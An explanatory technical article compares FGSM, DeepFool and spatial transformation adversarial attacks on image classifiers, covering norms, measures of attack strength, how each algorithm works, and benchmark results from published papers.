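# Comparing the strength of FGSM, DeepFool and spatial transformation attacks on image classifiers

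## What an attack on an image classifier is, and what its strength can mean

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, although a person would still give it the original one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers pixel values by a fixed amount, and DeepFool looks for the smallest pixel change that alters the prediction. Spatial transformation attacks rotate, translate or locally displace the content of the image instead of recolouring it. Researchers run such attacks mainly to find out how badly a classifier can fail, but they often also rank the attacks by strength, and "strength" has more than one meaning.

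### Images as points, and the distance between them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three channels, each with one value per pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The list is a vector, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to the image moves the point. The classifier uses the vector to compute one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score.

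Tiny changes to an image can cause an error. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a photograph that the neural network VGG-19 labels as a robin with 98.23% confidence. After FGSM changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, which a person cannot see, the network assigns a wrong category. For comparison, digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM, argued that a classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

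It is hard to write a formula for whether a person would still give the altered image its original label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception. Most researchers therefore settled for limiting the pixel norm, which measures the difference between two images pixel by pixel. One alternative is LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features and fitted to human judgements of similarity.

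Two norms of the pixel changes matter for FGSM and DeepFool. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently by size, as a four-pixel grey image shows.

| | Pixel values | ℓ∞ distance from original | ℓ2 distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 | – | – |
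| Every pixel raised by 0.10 | 0.30, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.10 | √(4 × 0.10²) = 0.20 |
| One pixel raised by 0.15 | 0.35, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.15 | √(0.15²) = 0.15 |

The uniform brightening is the smaller change in ℓ∞, but the single altered pixel is smaller in ℓ2. The gap between the two measures widens with the number of pixels. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the customary limits for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An attack that changes all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

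The same noise limit can also have different effects on different sets of images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits under noise of up to 0.3 per value, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A limit of 0.5 no longer serves its purpose, because it lets an attacker turn any image plain grey.

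### Allowed set, attack size and search procedure

An attack on an image classifier has three parts, and most confusion about strength comes from failing to distinguish them. The allowed set contains the altered versions of an image that the attack may produce. The attack size is the number that limits this set, such as a maximum pixel change, rotation angle or shift in pixels. The search procedure is the method used to look for an image in the set that the classifier gets wrong.

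Many search procedures use the gradient of the loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that is high when the network does badly on the correct label. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. Following the gradient often leads quickly to an error, but this is not guaranteed, because the search can stop where the loss is only locally high.

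Engstrom and colleagues varied the search while holding the set of allowed changes and their size fixed. They allowed rotations of up to 30° together with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. One procedure took 200 gradient steps through the possible angles and shifts. A second tried every combination on a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each of two directions, for 775 candidates per image. A third drew a handful of combinations at random and kept the worst. They found the grid much more powerful than the gradient steps. The gradient search alone would have made the classifiers seem more robust to rotation than they are, because a search can miss adversarial examples that are in the set.

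Some spatial attacks use a flow field instead of rotating the whole image. A flow field is a list of displacements, one for each pixel, that specifies where the pixel's new value is taken from. The allowed set is then a set of smooth distortions, and its size is harder to state than a rotation angle.

Attacks also differ in how they treat the size of the change. A fixed-size attack such as FGSM takes a size as input and tries to cause an error within it. A smallest-change attack such as DeepFool looks for the least change that causes an error, so the size is part of its result. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents these as two optimisation problems: find the image with the highest loss within a given distance of the original, or find the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Both are usually intractable to solve exactly, and published attacks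 only approximate the answer.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker normally needs white-box access, meaning access to the network's architecture and parameters, to compute a gradient with respect to the image. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that use the output probabilities, those that use only the predicted class, and those that rely on transfer, where the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and then tries them on the target. They list FGSM as working with white-box access or by transfer, and DeepFool as working only with white-box access. The grid and random searches of Engstrom and colleagues need only the model's outputs.

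Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography the principle that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows it completely. When comparing two attacks, however, the access each one needs still matters, because one may be usable against a system where the other is not.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder in theory, but aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses. Scionis and colleagues therefore steer some of their runs towards the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any resulting error. Dong and colleagues list DeepFool as untargeted only, whereas FGSM can be either. A comparison that mixes the aims would be unfair to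 whichever attack had the harder one.

### Accuracy under attack and success rate

Papers mostly report two measures of an attack's strength. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim, but papers differ on which images they count. This choice affects the success rate because no classifier labels every clean (unaltered) image correctly.

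Take two models and 1,000 test images each. Suppose that the attack never turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean images | 900 | 600 |
| Right after the attack | 360 | 360 |
| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 36% |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 540 / 900 = 60% | 240 / 600 = 40% |
| Success rate among all images | 640 / 1,000 = 64% | 640 / 1,000 = 64% |

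Judged by accuracy under attack, the attack is equally effective on both models, but it caused 540 new errors on model A and 240 on model B. This difference shows up only in the success rate among images the model classified correctly before the attack, which is how Dong and colleagues define success rate for untargeted attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks, divides by all images instead. Its success rate and accuracy under attack therefore always add up to 100%, and images the model already misclassified count as successful attacks of size zero.

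*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* applies DeepFool to network data rather than images. Its overall success rate counts every sample whose prediction changed, even if the prediction went from wrong to right. The paper also reports a rate for correctly classified samples alone, which excludes those cases.

Real models can differ in clean accuracy by as much as those in the example. The eight ImageNet models that Dong and colleagues tested ranged from 49.0% to 78.0% on clean images. An attack that reduced both the least and the most accurate of them to 45% would have spoiled about 8% of the first model's correct predictions and 42% of the second's. Defences are a common reason for low clean accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it resists that attack, can lower clean accuracy. In the same benchmark,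 the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 92.6% and an adversarially trained one 87.3%, though other factors contribute to some such differences.

Both figures are measured at a single attack size. Plotting accuracy under attack against attack size gives the accuracy curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the size increases. A smallest-change attack gives the whole curve in one run, because the experimenter only has to count how many of its changes exceed each size. With a fixed-size attack, the experimenter has to repeat the run at several sizes or search for the smallest size that works on each image. Scionis and colleagues argue that robustness is the whole curve rather than any point on it, and found that varying the size changed the rank of nearly every defended model they compared.

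### Three meanings of "stronger"

One attack can be stronger than another because it causes more errors at a given size. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one, on a small MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63%. With a limit of 0.02 per pixel, accuracy under PGD was 97.58%, almost the same as under FGSM. At middle and higher limits in the tested range, PGD did far more damage than FGSM, and at 0.15 accuracy under PGD fell to 32.47%. The comparison is sound because both attacks search the same set of perturbations. But the margin depends on the size, and someone who saw only the results at 0.02 would conclude that 20 steps are hardly better than one.

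"Stronger" can also mean that an attack needs a smaller change to cause the same errors. The usual measure is the mean or median size of the successful changes; the median is the size at which half the attacks succeed. For attacks without a size limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this size rather than the success rate. Any such attack should eventually succeed, even if it has to turn the picture into a picture of something else.

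Finally, a stronger attack can mean one that needs less computation or less knowledge of the model. Dong and colleagues use "attack strength" in the opposite sense, for the number of iterations or queries the attacker uses. Scionis and colleagues count every forward pass through the network (computing its scores) and every backward pass (computing a gradient) as one query. Attacks that need less knowledge of the model tend to need more computation. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may well need more than 100,000 queries.

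The three senses of strength need not agree, and for FGSM and DeepFool they do not. *AttackBench* ran both attacks on five CIFAR-10 models. For each image, it took the smallest successful change found by any of the tested attacks. It drew the resulting accuracy curve and scored each attack by how close its own curve came to that one. This score, called optimality, is 100% when the curves coincide. To give FGSM a curve, *AttackBench* searched for the smallest change size at which FGSM worked on each image, which is why FGSM needs more than one gradient here.

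| Cinà and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, size unlimited | Optimality | Forward / backward passes | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 97.6% | 62.9% | 40 / 20 | 7.9 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox), ℓ∞ | 98.3% | 46.8% | 129 / 128 | 64.1 s |
| FGSM adapted to ℓ2 | 97.6% | 37.9% | 41 / 20 | 28.1 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox), ℓ2 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 256 / 255 | 21.2 s |
| DeepFool (ART), ℓ2 | 84.9% | 32.3% | 269 / 1,341 | 317.8 s |

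In ℓ∞, DeepFool has a slightly higher success rate than FGSM, but this deserves little weight because the size of the changes was unlimited. FGSM scores better on the size of the changes and uses less computation. Foolbox and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) are software libraries with their own versions of DeepFool. In ℓ2, the Foolbox version scores a little better than FGSM on the size of the changes, and it finishes sooner despite making many more passes, so the comparison of computation depends on whether time or passes are counted. With the ART version, the ℓ2 order reverses. The five rows are good evidence that the answer depends on the measure used. They are weak evidence of which algorithm is better at its best, because they all come from a list of the benchmark's worst performers.

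*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difficulty in comparing attacks to papers that use different models, different measures and unequal amounts of computation. It adds that an attack may do well at one perturbation size and poorly at another, which can't be seen from a success rate at a single size. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "there is no universally strongest attack", since each attack makes its own assumptions about the model.

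*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* applies ten attacks from ART to an image classifier, including a fast gradient attack, DeepFool and a spatial transformation attack, and judges each by how far it lowers the model's accuracy. But the attack that lowers accuracy most is not necessarily the strongest. The FGSM result depends on how much the experimenter allowed pixels to change, and the spatial result depends on the limits set for rotation and shift, while DeepFool had no preset limit.

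## How FGSM and DeepFool work

FGSM and DeepFool both approximate the classifier as linear, so the loss and the class scores change at a constant rate in any given direction. This makes the most harmful step easy to compute. FGSM computes it once, for a fixed size. DeepFool computes how large the step must be to reach the boundary with another class, and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

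### The FGSM step

Let x be the pixel values of an image, J the loss on its correct label, and g the gradient of J at x, with one entry per pixel value. A small change η to the image alters the loss by roughly the sum of the products of matching entries:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets each ηᵢ take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever the other entries are. The sum is therefore largest when each product is as large as it can be: ηᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

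x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

If a four-pixel grey image has values 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40 and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2.0, 0.1, 0.9), FGSM with ε = 0.10 changes the values to 0.30, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The estimated rise in the loss is 0.10 × (0.5 + 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.35. The third pixel changes as much as the second, although it contributes only a twentieth as much to the rise. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving the third pixel unchanged would not allow the second to change any further. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, and the best step for a linear loss then changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. FGSM's step is therefore the best linear step for the ℓ∞ norm only.

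Small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the inputs. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its expected effect on the output is zero.

Much of FGSM's appeal was its speed, since it needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to generate adversarial examples throughout training, and the optimisation methods of the time were too slow for that.

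### Where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This loss is curved, but it always rises as y(w·x + b) falls, so the most harmful image in the allowed set is the one that minimizes y(w·x + b), a linear function of the pixels. The change −y·ε·sign(w) achieves this minimum, lowering the value by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM makes the same change because the gradient of the loss has the signs of −y·w at every point. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) also attributes FGSM's exactness on linear models to the constant direction of the gradient.

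Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. No attack with the same ε could have raised this model's error rate further.

With three or more classes, the FGSM step may not be exact even for a model without hidden layers. The gradient mixes the weight vectors of several classes, in proportions that shift as the class probabilities change. In a deep network, changing the image also changes which internal units respond and how strongly, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step.

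Goodfellow and colleagues expected the FGSM step to work on deep networks, although these networks are not fully linear, because designers choose nearly linear components to make them easier to train. They offered the error rates they measured as evidence.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
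| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to several classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions, while each unit in an RBF network responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The RBF network is the least linear model in the table, so its low confidence fits the linear explanation.

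A change of 0.25 leaves MNIST digits readable because nearly every pixel is either black or white. For CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the ordinary pixel range. The 87.15% result is therefore not directly comparable with results at 8/255, which use a different scale.

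Goodfellow and colleagues also mention another simple attack that worked reliably, "rotating x by a small angle" towards the gradient. Here x is the vector of pixel values, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Rotating it changes the individual values but keeps its Euclidean length the same. The attack therefore recolours pixels without moving them, so it is not a spatial transformation despite the word "rotating". The operation doesn't require an image, and Goodfellow and colleagues later apply it to the hidden layers of a network.

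### Why accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound

A classifier's worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly in every allowed altered version. FGSM tries one altered version per image. If the classifier gets that version wrong, the image doesn't count towards worst-case accuracy. If it gets that version right, it may still get another allowed version wrong. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore always at least as high as worst-case accuracy.

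The same holds for every attack, so the important difference is how far each one remains from the true value. PGD takes many small steps, which lets it search the allowed set more thoroughly than FGSM. At each step, it computes a new gradient, follows its signs, and moves any value that has left the set back to the edge. It can also start from several random points in the set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied both attacks to networks they had trained on PGD examples.

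| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | – | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starting points | – | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM overstated the accuracy by at least 10.3 percentage points. On MNIST, FGSM missed more than half of the errors that the strongest PGD run found. Mądry and colleagues also found that harmful changes line up less with the original gradient as they grow, and that some point partly against it. A single step along that gradient cannot find such changes.

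Results from one-step attacks alone show the same weakness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) report that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 32/255. They also tested a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An ordinary network's accuracy under this attack was 27.2% at 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with perturbation size, because the larger set of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one. At least 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy at 16/255 are therefore due to the attack failing to find adversarial images that exist.

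Researchers can occasionally compute a network's exact worst-case accuracy. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this for a small MNIST network using mixed-integer programming, which can determine whether the allowed set contains any adversarial example. With ε = 0.1, accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% in the exact worst case, a difference of less than one percentage point. The calculation is too slow for networks trained on larger datasets.

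### Models that resist FGSM and fail against PGD

The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks can be very large when a model has been trained on one-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on examples from the one-step least-likely-class attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 74.5% under that attack, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 3.0% when they applied the same attack in many small steps. Testing only the one-step version would have made the defence look almost completely effective.

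Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and they believe the network learns to recognise the simple pattern that the step adds, which reveals the label. The effect disappeared in their tests when the attack did not use the correct label, and they advise against evaluating robustness with standard FGSM.

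*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label, and offers a different explanation. In networks trained on one-step examples, the gradient changes quickly as the image moves away from the original. Over a certain range of step sizes, it points slightly against the initial gradient, so a longer step in the initial direction lowers the loss and helps the classifier. Under either explanation, a classifier can have high accuracy against FGSM because the step is weak.

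Wong and colleagues examined the problem on CIFAR-10 with a strong test that ran PGD for 50 steps from ten random starting points, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They varied only a few details of the training.

| Training attack, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point in the allowed set | 85.32% | 44.01% |
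| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

For the networks at 0.00%, accuracy under PGD rose at first during training, then dropped to zero within a couple of passes through the training data, while the networks became better at resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. A small PGD test during training reveals it, and stopping at that point left the network in the first row with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

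One suspected reason FGSM training fails is a lack of variety in the training examples, because FGSM from the original image only changes a pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this idea by training with PGD but forcing every change to exactly −ε or +ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training and 0.00% with FGSM, so variety in the size of the changes is not what protects a network. The paper's explanation is that a random start helps by making the total change smaller on average, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate.

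The random start also has limits. With ε = 16/255, the same paper reported 22.24% for FGSM training with a random start and 30.65% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start postponed the collapse from about the 20th to the 70th pass through the data. FGSM can thus be good enough to train a robust model, if the model is then tested with a stronger attack.

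### What evaluators use instead

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network assigns almost 100% probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. FGSM has the same problem because the sign of zero is zero, so it leaves pixels with a zero gradient unchanged.

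Croce and Hein's first remedy is Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. They also introduce a loss based on the ratio of two differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. On one defended CIFAR-10 model with a reported accuracy under attack of 66.9%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 69.62% of the images correctly classified. The new loss lowered this to 36.58%, and targeting each of nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 29.73%. All three runs searched the same set of allowed images.

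AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while Square Attack uses random search and requires only the model's output scores. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On the model just described, 26.93% of images were still correctly classified, a lower share than under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

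Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, using the same settings for each. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher. The strongest single attack on an MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and reduced accuracy to 88.56%. This doesn't contradict their conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but it shows why an evaluation should include other kinds of search.

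AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that by then covered more than 120 defended models. For each model, the leaderboard lists accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best estimate known from any attack, because AutoAttack too gives only an upper bound. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences, and researchers still use it that way. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ limits, on 1,024 validation images per model.

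### DeepFool's step to the nearest boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives the image a different label.

Suppose that a linear classifier has two classes and decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The points where f is zero form its decision boundary, a flat surface perpendicular to w. The shortest way from an image x₀ to this surface is the perpendicular, and the change that leads there is

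r = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The length of r, and so the distance to the boundary, is |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖₂.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, 0.60 and 0.50, and the classifier is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.3. Then f is 0.5 and w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 away. DeepFool changes the image by −(0.5 / 25) × (3, 4) = (−0.06, −0.08), which moves it to (0.54, 0.42), where f is zero.

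With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the predicted class and each of the others. DeepFool uses a linear approximation to estimate the distance to each boundary, dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not be the one with the runner-up class. For example, if the runner-up trails by 1 point and the difference in scores changes by at most 2 points per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.5 away. A third class that trails by 2 points is closer, at 0.2, if its difference changes by up to 10 points per unit.

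DeepFool divides a difference in scores by a difference in gradients, so multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the step unchanged. The rescaling that can disable FGSM therefore doesn't affect DeepFool, as long as DeepFool uses the raw scores rather than the probabilities computed from them. DeepFool requires more computation than FGSM because every step needs a gradient for each class under consideration.

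DeepFool also has versions for other norms. To find the smallest change in an ℓp norm, it measures the gradient difference in the ℓq norm, where q = p/(p − 1). For ℓ∞, this is the sum of the absolute values, and the change has the same size in every pixel. In the two-pixel example, both values fall by 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.071. FGSM would move this image in the same direction and change its label with any ε above 0.071. For a linear classifier with two classes, ℓ∞ DeepFool therefore makes the same change as FGSM with the smallest sufficient ε, which DeepFool calculates for each image.

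### Repetition, overshoot and the stopping rule

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so a single step rarely ends exactly on one. DeepFool therefore recomputes the gradients at the new point, picks the nearest boundary again and takes another step. It stops as soon as the predicted label differs from the original one and returns the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three repetitions were usually enough.

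With two classes, this procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. Newton's method can approach the zero from one side without ever crossing it. For example, if a single pixel starts at 0.9 and the function is f(x) = x² − 0.25, which is zero at 0.5, successive steps lead to 0.589, 0.507 and 0.50004, all on the original side. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, a setting called the overshoot. After three steps the total change is just under 0.4, and the extra 2% moves the pixel to about 0.492, where the label is different.

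DeepFool is greedy. It chooses each step using only the current point and never revises earlier steps, so an early step towards one class may turn out to be a detour if the boundary curves away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm need not converge to the smallest possible change. The size of the change it finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, just as accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When either bound is loose, the model looks more robust than it is.

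To judge how good the approximation is, its developers compared DeepFool with an older attack that solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. On a Network in Network model for CIFAR-10, the average relative size of the change was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the older attack. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and the older attack took more than 50. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the sizes were 0.030 and 0.039. DeepFool's changes were on average at least as small as those of the much slower method, but both methods are approximations and may overestimate the smallest change needed.

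### What DeepFool measures

DeepFool keeps changing an image until the classifier's label changes. If the run finishes, an image that was first labelled correctly ends up with a wrong label, so accuracy after the attack would be close to zero for both fragile and robust models. The models would differ only in the size of the changes needed to change the label.

Any accuracy that remains after a DeepFool attack usually has a technical cause. A run may reach its maximum number of steps before the label changes. DeepFool also moves the image away from the predicted label, whereas standard FGSM uses the correct label. If the classifier was already wrong, DeepFool may therefore push the image into the correct class.

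The size of the change DeepFool makes to each image is more informative than the accuracy after the attack. Suppose DeepFool changes the labels of five correctly classified images with ℓ2 changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Accuracy on these images falls to 0%, but with a limit of 0.5 only the first three changes would count, and accuracy would be 40%. The 40% figure can be compared with the accuracy after a fixed-size attack under the same limit. Papers on fixed-size attacks customarily report a success rate at one size, while papers on attacks like DeepFool report a median distance. Cinà and colleagues point out that these two measures cannot be compared directly.

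Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarise the distances in a single number, ρ, by dividing the length of each change by the length of the image vector and averaging the results over the test set. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, ρ was 0.0019, so a change about 500 times smaller than the image was typically enough to change the prediction. For a small MNIST network, ρ was 0.20.

Dividing by the length of the image vector makes ρ depend on the images as well as on the classifier. A change of length 0.2 is 1% of an image vector of length 20 but 2% of one of length 10, so the same change counts for more in a dark image. Subtracting the average colour before the calculation, as many networks require, would also alter ρ. Because ρ is an average, it does not show how many images have an adversarial example within a given limit.

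The choice of attack can change how effective a defence appears, even when both attacks measure robustness as a distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both attacks after each pass through the data. For FGSM they used the smallest ε that caused errors on 90% of the images, because on some datasets even a very large ε did not fool the classifier on every image. Measurements with FGSM exaggerated the benefit of the extra training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass that was visible with DeepFool. DeepFool gave the better estimate of robustness in these tests because it fooled the classifier with smaller changes, and any successful change proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance.

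### Later smallest-change attacks

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) present a family of more accurate attacks that generalises DeepFool. They aim for a better balance between computation and accuracy under ℓ2 distance, because they consider existing methods either too inaccurate or in need of too much computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli was also the first author of the original DeepFool paper, so the revision amounts to an acknowledgement that smaller changes than DeepFool's are possible. They also use the new attacks for adversarial training.

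FAB, the smallest-change attack in AutoAttack, also uses linearised boundaries. Its untargeted form needs the gradients of all classes at each step, which Croce and Hein found required too much computation for datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes. They therefore use a version that considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, and run it for nine targets. AutoAttack counts a FAB result only if the change stays within the size limit, so FAB's accuracy figures are comparable with Auto-PGD's, unlike those from a DeepFool run with no size limit.

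On most of the 49 models, FAB came close to the combined result of all four attacks. For the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.75% under FAB and 44.04% under all four. But the distances a smallest-change attack finds are unreliable when its gradients are unreliable. On another defended model, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

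Classifiers with a random component are also harder to attack with FAB, because it returns images on or very near the boundary, where a slight variation in the classifier can restore the correct label. On one such model, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 9.92% under the combined attack. DeepFool probably has the same problem, because its overshoot moves the image only 2% beyond the point where the search ended.

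## Ranking FGSM against DeepFool in a shared norm

FGSM and DeepFool both change pixel values without moving the pixels, so they can be ranked using the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between each adversarial image and its original. The ranking depends on which norm the experimenter uses, how ε is chosen for FGSM, and whether the images are tested on the attacked model or a different one.

### The comparison in the DeepFool paper

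To compare FGSM with DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first had to choose FGSM's perturbation size, ε. They used a single ε for all images on each network, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of them. They then compared the two attacks by ρ, the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's.

| Network and images | Relative ℓ2 size, DeepFool | Relative ℓ2 size, FGSM | Time per image, DeepFool | Time per image, FGSM |
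|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On the ImageNet networks, they were 13 times as large for CaffeNet and 25 times for GoogLeNet. DeepFool took roughly four to ten times as long to compute. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop, so only times for the same network are comparable.

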